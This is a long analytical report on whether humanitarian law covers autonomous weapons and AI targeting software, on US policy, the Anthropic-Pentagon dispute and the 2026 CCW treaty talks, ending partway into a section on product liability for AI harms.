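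The six criteria were made to fit past cases, so predicting a new one is a stronger test. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied them to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Watts found signs of both tolerance and resistance, and judged that resistance prevailed, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Watts therefore thought states were unlikely to accept a ban in advance, or a specific rule with meaningful ratification, in the immediate future. Ten years later they have accepted neither, but this supports the criteria only slightly because new weapons treaties are rare.

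## Does existing humanitarian law cover autonomous weapons and AI targeting?

Few governments or lawyers claim that weapons that choose their own targets are exempt from the law of war. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion that humanitarian law applies to future weapons. The dispute is about whether the existing rules are sufficient. Some lawyers think they are, because the rules regulate how commanders use a weapon, regardless of its technology. Critics, including the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, think the rules depend on a person judging each attack, and that some autonomous weapons remove that judgment.

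The usual definition comes from the US Defense Department, which in 2012 described an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that this includes the guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Even a landmine fits the definition if being triggered counts as selecting a target, although the Pentagon excludes mines.

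*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argued that a ban on fully autonomous weapons was premature because none had gone beyond the design stage. That is no longer a good argument. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drones now fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and software that recognises targets automatically is routine there. It describes Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy in the field.

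### The case that the rules are enough

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) argue in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the law should treat an autonomous weapon as it treats a rifle. (Reisner formerly headed the Israeli army's international law department.) Lawyers first ask whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, and few weapons are. The commander who activates it must then obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A commander who knows that a weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers may send it over open desert but has to think much harder about sending it over a building site.

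The Texas article concludes that using the autonomous weapon even at the building site may sometimes be lawful, if destroying the enemy's tanks is critical, the weapon is the most accurate one available, and the risk to the bulldozer drivers does not outweigh the advantage.

The article argues that in a war between regular armies, telling lawful from unlawful targets is largely a matter of recognising objects, which machines can do. A missile that homes in on radar signals only has to recognise a radar. Soldiers are harder to classify because the law protects those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Critics say that a machine cannot read intentions, but under Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol, soldiers who want to surrender must express that intention clearly, for example by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, and software can learn to recognise such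 gestures. This seems a good answer for surrender, provided the weapon actually has such software.

The article's answer on wounded soldiers is weaker. An infantryman in a trench can see that an enemy is helpless, whereas a pilot usually cannot, and the law judges each by the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal acquitted him of that charge because his judgment was reasonable given what he knew. Applied to autonomous weapons, the rule might let an army reduce its duties by buying weapons with poorer sensors. Article 57 of the Protocol limits this by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the Protocol does not forbid attacking the target. This includes checking for wounded soldiers, but the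 article does not specify which sensors an army must buy.

Some defenders go further and say autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. Machines do not panic or take revenge, and the ICRC remarked in 2011 that human soldiers' record of obeying the law is far from perfect. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that soldiers also feel compassion, and that taking them out of the decision would "undermine essential non-legal safeguards for civilians". Both effects are plausible, and nobody has the battlefield data to say which is larger.

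### The case that they are not

The ICRC's main argument, set out in a 2021 position paper, is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. Someone firing a rifle chooses the target and the moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a kind of target, such as anything that looks like a tank, and the weapon strikes when its sensors find a match. Yet Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and proportionality depends on facts that can change within minutes, such as who is standing next to the tank. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to limit how long and over what area others may operate. On 18 November 2026 the ICRC again warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human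 control over the use of force.

Unpredictability is the hardest point for the other side. Anderson and colleagues accept that people may be unable to predict what a learning system will do, to understand its reasoning at the time or to reconstruct it afterwards. They reply that soldiers already rely on equipment whose inner workings they do not understand. They also point out that the rule against uncontrollable weapons is about effects, such as the uncontrolled spread of a germ, so a weapon whose choices are uncertain but whose explosion is small does not break it.

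The second reply is a correct reading of the rule. The first is only partly right, because a gunner who has no idea how the aiming computer works still knows what the gun is pointing at, while the user of an autonomous weapon lacks that information.

### Six hours over a village

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander launches one at six in the morning to destroy a tank somewhere in an area ten kilometres across. It can fly for six hours, and enemy jamming prevents anyone from contacting it after launch. Photographs from the previous evening show several tanks and a nearly empty village. At eleven the munition detects a tank beside the village well, where families who returned that morning are collecting water, and attacks.

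Only the commander could have judged proportionality, and only at six, from the evening's photographs. Since nobody could know which tank the munition would find, that judgment had to cover every place where it might find one. If the commander had no reason to expect the families and had made the feasible checks, the launch was probably lawful, however many of them died. It was probably unlawful if people came back to the well every morning and the commander knew it or could easily have found out.

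The duty to call off a disproportionate attack arises only when the problem "becomes apparent". A pilot arriving at eleven might see the families and turn away, but with the munition, the problem doesn't become apparent to anyone. Its makers could program it to break off when it detects a group of people. That would help, but someone would have chosen the threshold in advance, without knowing how much this particular tank mattered.

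Judging an attack at launch also hides rare disasters in an average. Suppose one flight in twenty ends like this one and kills ten people, while the other nineteen harm no civilians. The expected harm at launch is half a death per flight. Many commanders would accept that to destroy a tank, but few would approve the strike at the well if they could see it.

Defenders can point out that artillery shells and cruise missiles also arrive after the situation has changed, but a shell lands within a minute or two at a place that somebody picked. A better reply is that the law already deals with the problem, because a commander who cannot make a reasonable estimate for six hours over a hundred square kilometres must choose a shorter flight, a smaller area or another weapon. Pentagon policy similarly requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's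 intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator.

However, no rule specifies how many hours or kilometres an autonomous weapon may operate within. One conscientious commander could set a limit of twenty minutes and another six hours, and both could claim to have followed Article 57. The critics have the better case here, because existing law identifies the right question but gives little guidance on answering it. Jamming makes the problem harder because it can cut the commander's link to the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher gave jamming as one of the main reasons they expected armies to take people out of targeting decisions, so autonomy is often most useful when a commander cannot correct a mistake.

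### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether its use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Anderson and colleagues identify three grounds on which a weapon is unlawful in itself:

- Nobody can aim it at a military target when using it as its designers intended.
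- It causes combatants unnecessary suffering, as shells filled with glass fragments do.
- Nobody can control its harmful effects.

None of these makes a weapon illegal merely because it is autonomous, but Schmitt and Thurnher expect that some conceivable systems would fail such a review even without a new treaty.

Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel, which have not joined, have long run similar reviews. Only a minority of states are known to have a formal procedure, and the Protocol does not require states to publish the results. Anderson and colleagues report that scholars widely regard reviewing new weapons ("means of warfare") as a requirement of customary law, but that there is no such consensus on reviewing new tactics and procedures ("methods of warfare").

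A review also assumes that the weapon in the field will behave like the one the lawyers examined. A shell does not change after testing, but target-recognition software may change every few weeks as engineers retrain it on new images, and each version may make different mistakes. If a new version recognises camouflaged tanks better but also mistakes more tractors for tanks, the lawyers' conclusion about the old one may no longer hold. ICRC guidance published in 2006 calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function, but nobody has settled how large a software change must be to require one. A weapon that kept learning after launch would be even harder to review, because there would be no finished version to test.

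Software can also become unreliable without changing. Suppose an army tests a recognition system on vehicles in summer fields, and by winter the enemy has welded metal cages onto its tanks while farmers have done the same to protect their tractors from drones. The system's error rate would then differ from the one found in the review, even though the review was honest.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires this when the way a system operates changes, for example through machine learning. This is sensible, but armies in Ukraine now adapt their drones in weeks, and a test programme that takes months would either delay every improvement or come too late. A workable compromise might be to approve a range of changes and error rates in advance, and to require a full review only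 when a new version falls outside it. Somebody would then have to decide what error rate is acceptable. The law gives no figure, though Anderson and colleagues suggest holding the machine to the standard that applies to a human soldier.

General-purpose AI models are also difficult to assess, because whether a weapon is indiscriminate depends on the uses its designers intended, and the designers of a commercial language model did not intend it as a weapon. Lawyers would have to review the particular system that an army builds with the model, and review it again when the supplier replaces the model with a newer one.

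### Software that proposes targets

AI decision-support systems are legally simpler, at least on paper. The software proposes targets based on phone records, drone video and other intelligence, and a person approves or rejects each one. The link between a human decision and each attack, which the ICRC worries about losing, therefore seems intact. The question is how much that person has to check before the approval satisfies the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target.

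The best-known reports concern Israel's war in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but produced 100 a day with an AI system during the fighting of May 2021. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Intelligence officers told Abraham that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

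If the officers' account is accurate, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked for attack. These figures are rough illustrations, because the reports do not show that officers checked every name in the same way or that the military attacked everyone on the list.

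American forces have disclosed less about individual strikes but have described similar gains in speed. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and assign targets. It reports that a targeting team of about 20 people could match the output of a unit that needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

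No treaty sets a minimum review time, and it would be a mistake to write one. States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew may have only 20 seconds when a rocket launcher is about to fire, but when a suspected militant is asleep at home, an officer can usually wait an hour for more evidence. On the facts Abraham reported, it is hard to see how a 20-second review could have been everything feasible. Under the Protocol, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel accepts the duty to verify targets as customary law.

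What an officer checks probably matters more than how long the check takes. Confirming from a photograph that the target is male does not test whether he is a fighter. An officer who sees the evidence behind the recommendation, or compares it with a source the software did not use, can catch an error. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and an officer under pressure to approve a hundred targets a day has little reason to resist it.

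AI targeting software does not necessarily make attacks less lawful. It could also warn an officer that a building is a school or that a family has moved in, and if such warnings become easy to produce, it will be harder to argue that checking was not feasible. But humanitarian law judges attacks one at a time and does not limit how many an army may carry out. Until recently, the labour of finding targets did much to limit that number, although nobody had written this down as a protection for civilians.

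Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that software which selects targets and directs drones should count as an autonomous weapon system once it can work without an operator. They want to help the United States field such software faster, but the change would also put it under the same controls as the weapons. That seems right whatever one thinks of their aim, because an army that reviewed only the drone would miss the software that selects its targets.

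### Who answers for a mistake

Under the Protocol and the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are responsible for crimes they order. They are also liable if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and did not take the measures in their power to prevent or punish them. This second form of liability, called command responsibility, is hard to apply to machines because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

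The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap, and Human Rights Watch developed the point in *Mind the Gap* (2015). An autonomous munition might, for example, attack a school bus although nothing in its tests suggested that it would. The programmer wrote the code years earlier, and neither the commander nor the operator wanted to hit a bus. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so it may be impossible to convict anyone.

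The usual reply is that people are always involved. Schmitt and Thurnher note that somebody has to program the system's limits and somebody must decide to use it in a particular place. An officer who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers has launched an indiscriminate attack, even if software chose the victims. The state is also responsible for its armed forces' violations and may owe compensation, whether or not anybody goes to prison.

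This covers deliberate misuse but not carelessness, a problem that already exists without autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people because its crew had mistaken the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, saying the attack was unintentional and so not a war crime. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute requires more than recklessness by default.

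Defenders are therefore right that autonomy did not create the gap, but it may widen it. When a soldier kills civilians, investigators can ask what the soldier saw and intended, but when an autonomous weapon does, the fault is more likely to lie in poor testing or a badly chosen area, which criminal law covers least well. Requiring the weapon to record what it detected and why it attacked would help, and would not require new crimes. Investigators could use the record to tell whether a commander was careless, and a commander who knows this is likely to be more careful.

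### What American policy requires

The United States has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stresses that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase people often attribute to it. The directive does require senior officials to review such a weapon before the Pentagon develops or fields it, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for operator-supervised defensive systems.

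FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review. The process may have deterred reckless projects, or developers may have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

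Other governments use similar but not identical phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, contrasts the American wording with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with British policy, which refers to both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". According to the site, 42 states, not including Australia, supported meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. Although these phrases sound like legal tests, a commander planning the flight over the village could not use any of them to decide whether six hours was too long.

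On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to Breaking Defense, the retired general Jack Shanahan, a veteran of such policy debates, thought the deadline realistic for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Its section on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and privacy but does not mention targeting.

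Congress may write some of this into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail about what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of its target data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These provisions would help considerably with the accountability problem. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Both houses would still have to approve the bill.

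Written rules also depend on people following them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Meanwhile, the military is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

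### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

In January 2026 Hegseth required companies supplying AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including declaring the company a supply chain risk, and a legal battle followed.

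Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) splits the dispute into two questions: who controls a system once the military is using it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. The Pentagon has a strong case on the first, because no army can rely on software that a supplier might switch off during a battle. The June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations says people largely see this as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

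The second question depends on whether existing law is enough. The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on military use and that a private company may not add its own. There is a democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But "any lawful use" does not exclude fully autonomous weapons as such, because neither humanitarian law nor Directive 3000.09 forbids them. The law also leaves commanders and weapons reviewers to decide whether to use unreliable software, and they may know less about a model's failures than the company that trained it.

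A supplier's refusal is also a poor substitute for a legal rule, because it binds only that supplier's customers and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with fewer objections. Anthropic's limits could keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, but they could not set a standard for how reliable such a weapon must be before a commander may use it.

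## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

States could settle the argument about existing law by writing new law, and most of them say they want to. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013 without agreeing on any binding rules. The main obstacle is that any one country can block a decision in that forum, and Russia and the United States oppose a treaty. Most other states have so far preferred to continue the talks there rather than write a treaty that those two countries would not join.

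### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The Convention is mainly a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Rules on autonomous weapons would probably form a sixth protocol.

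The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them formally objects. They last adopted a protocol in 2003, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, points out. (Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a legal advocacy group that favours a treaty.)

The consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the talks because nobody can outvote them. But it protects them more than they need, since a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia, for example, could let one pass and then decline to join. Opponents probably block texts anyway because a treaty puts pressure even on countries that stay outside it. Allies and critics start to judge those countries by its rules, which may in time become customary law.

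### From the first talks to the experts' text

The parties decided in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons, and they met in May 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must review new weapons under their existing obligations. No principle bans or limits any particular weapon, which is probably why everyone could accept them.

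In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the result would be a treaty or a voluntary declaration. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" between sessions. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the Convention.

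The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. They define a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of at least one weapon and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target and cause loss of life without its operator intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari considers the report a significant breakthrough but the definition only a mixed success. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. That wording excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it.

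The chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors and computers, one drone may find a target, a server may confirm it and another drone may attack, and different machines may do the same work an hour later. All of them might count as components because they are capable of contributing, and armies might have to review equipment that is not a weapon. The wording could also cover the targeting software that Bondar and Mande of CSIS want to regulate together with the drones, although it is unclear whether the experts intended that.

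### What the text would ban and require

The group's July draft, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) analyses, combined bans with conditions on use. It would have banned using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. This largely repeats the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so the conditions on use would have added more. States would have had to test weapons in realistic and varied settings and ensure that the functions for finding and attacking targets were adequately predictable and reliable. The draft also required traceability and explainability, which would help investigators after a mistake.

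The draft required "human judgement and control" and listed four kinds of measure for achieving it. In earlier versions of the rolling text, these included limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon could operate. Human control in this sense means that people understand the weapon well enough, and restrict its use tightly enough, to foresee what it will do. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The drafts did not specify a number of hours or kilometres, so the commander who launches a munition over the village for six hours would still have to choose those limits.

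The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore a rule from earlier versions that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying soldiers, but the bus may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status does not change this way, so a weapon restricted to tanks is less likely to hit something the law protects.

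American and Russian negotiators removed a number of safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The text the group adopted is therefore weaker than the July draft. Because the group decides by consensus, the majority had to accept the cuts or have no agreed text to take to the Review Conference in November.

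### How many states want a treaty

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary, so a government that wants only guidelines could vote yes.

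Other counts are lower. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty at some point. The figure of 98 is probably the most useful for judging the conference, though it is still far short of consensus.

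There were two proposals before the conference opened. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Either protocol would bind the states that accepted it.

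### The Seventh Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

Just before the conference opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and on Wednesday Brazil's delegate reminded the conference that armies were already using autonomous weapons.

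The fullest account of national positions is a Guardian report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). It lists China, Iran, Ukraine, and European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China's support may mean less than it seems. In 2018 it said that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as systems that nobody can stop once started, which would cover hardly any real weapons.

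The same report says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. This seems to conflict with the statement about European and NATO states. Perhaps Britain, France and Germany would have accepted a protocol but were pressing for something weaker. In any case, Europe was divided, since Austria, Belgium and Ireland were leading the campaign for a treaty.

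The United States opposed a binding treaty too, and proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate. But diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept, while Russia was filibustering. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

The table follows Løvold's (2026) account, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, of how the mandate changed over the last days.

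| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, October | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
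| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Friday's wording confused delegates, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols under it. That night the treaty's supporters dropped the word "protocol", hoping to win the support of Russia and the United States. Russia then objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The conference ended shortly before five in the morning with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. States have yet to decide its legal form.

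### Progress or collapse?

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces this statement next to a Swissinfo report that calls the same outcome a minimal consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" and also of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament diplomacy could still function (*Killer robots*, 2026).

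The new mandate can be seen as progress compared with the old one. From 2023 the experts could only list elements that an instrument might contain, but now they have to draft the instrument itself by a set date. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" also matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Russia itself, that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024.

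But unlike that mandate, the one from Geneva does not name a convention. This is the strongest argument of those who call the outcome a failure. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a statement by its chair Max Tegmark, calls it "an empty agreement" that will prolong the discussions for years. Løvold notes that Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text when the drafting ends.

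The critics seem closer to the truth, because an opponent of binding rules gave up almost nothing by accepting this mandate. It can weaken the draft for two years, as happened to the experts' report, and then insist that whatever is left be voluntary. The American and Chinese presidents did discuss human control of autonomous weapons that same week. The process could still produce a treaty if Moscow and Washington change their minds, but the mandate gives neither government a reason to do so.

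### Taking the subject to the General Assembly

Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The UN General Assembly is the obvious candidate because it decides by vote and includes countries outside the CCW, several of which the Geneva conference shut out of its negotiations. On the conference's last day, the delegation of Egypt, which has signed the CCW but never ratified it, shouted at the chair in protest.

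The Assembly has already adopted one arms treaty after it failed to win consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020.

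The Assembly also convened the conference that adopted the nuclear weapons ban treaty in 2017, by 122 votes to 1. None of the nuclear-armed states took part and none has joined. An Assembly vote can produce a text over a great power's objections, but each state decides whether to be bound. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fall between these two cases, since several states that own or are building such weapons say they could accept some rules.

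### Landmines, cluster munitions and a treaty among the willing

States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their mine protocol but did not ban the weapon. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did. The United States had asked for an exception for mines in Korea and did not sign after the others refused.

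The history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is closer to the present case. In November 2006 a CCW Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway invited willing states to Oslo the following February, and they adopted a ban 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the Guardian that a treaty needs 15 months. The CCW continued its own talks until 2011, when the United States backed a protocol that would have allowed many cluster munitions. About 50 countries objected because it was weaker than the ban they had already adopted. This time the consensus rule worked against the major military powers, because it let those countries block the protocol.

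By negotiating outside the CCW, supporters of both bans got clear rules without the exceptions that the main military powers wanted. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty also influenced some countries that never joined. The United States, for example, used almost no mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

Bans that major military powers have not joined are harder to keep when war is close. Russia, China, India and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. The 1899 balloon declaration released its parties once a non-party entered the war, but the landmine treaty has no such clause. A country with a powerful neighbour outside the treaty must therefore keep to the ban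 alone or withdraw, as five countries near Russia recently did. Ukraine, also a party, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to regulate by treaty than landmines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone with a human operator and one that chooses its own targets may differ only in their software. Few armies considered landmines essential when the treaty banning them was signed in 1997, whereas drones now carry out most strikes in Ukraine. Ukraine may be willing to accept a protocol that also binds Russia, but it seems very unlikely to give up autonomous drones while Russia keeps them.

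A treaty among willing states would probably have to regulate more than it banned. It could set the limits on time, area and targets that the Geneva drafts left open, and require testing and records. Armies would lose some flexibility but could keep most of their drones, so they would find the treaty easier to obey in wartime than a complete ban. It would not restrain Russia or the United States directly, but it would bind many of their suppliers and some American allies. Those allies would have to ask what an American weapon does before using it in a joint operation.

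Supporters of a treaty can start negotiating elsewhere without leaving the CCW, since the talks on cluster munitions ran inside and outside it for years. But if Watts is right that widely held weapons are harder to ban, supporters would have to decide soon, because far more armies will have bought autonomous weapons by the time the result comes in 2028.

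## Who is liable under existing law when an AI system harms someone?

People are suing chatbot makers over injuries and deaths that they blame on the chatbots. Judges have to decide these cases under laws that mostly predate chatbots.

A claimant can sue for breach of contract, but the company that wrote the contract has usually limited its liability. A negligence claim requires proof that somebody was careless, which is hard to show when a model's developers cannot fully explain its answers. Strict liability, which American judges developed for faulty goods in the 1960s, requires only that a defective product caused the harm. It is usually the most attractive option, but the claimant has to show that software is a product.

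### Electricity, horseradish and software

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) introduced strict liability in what is now the EU. It defined a product as any movable item except unprocessed farm produce and game, and explicitly included electricity, which avoided the argument that had divided German and Dutch judges in theft cases. Ireland narrowed the rule on electricity in its national law. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Liability For Defective Products Act, 1991* (1991), electricity counts as a product only if the damage results from a failure in generating it.

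The 1985 directive did not mention software. Faulty brake software clearly made a car defective, but lawyers disagreed about programs downloaded separately. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a newspaper containing harmful advice was not a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the tip suffered a toxic skin reaction. The judges held that the advice was a service, unrelated to the printed newspaper as a physical product.

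*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. The table compares the two.

| Point | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Movable items and electricity | Also software and digital manufacturing files |
| Psychological harm | Not mentioned | Covered if medically recognised |
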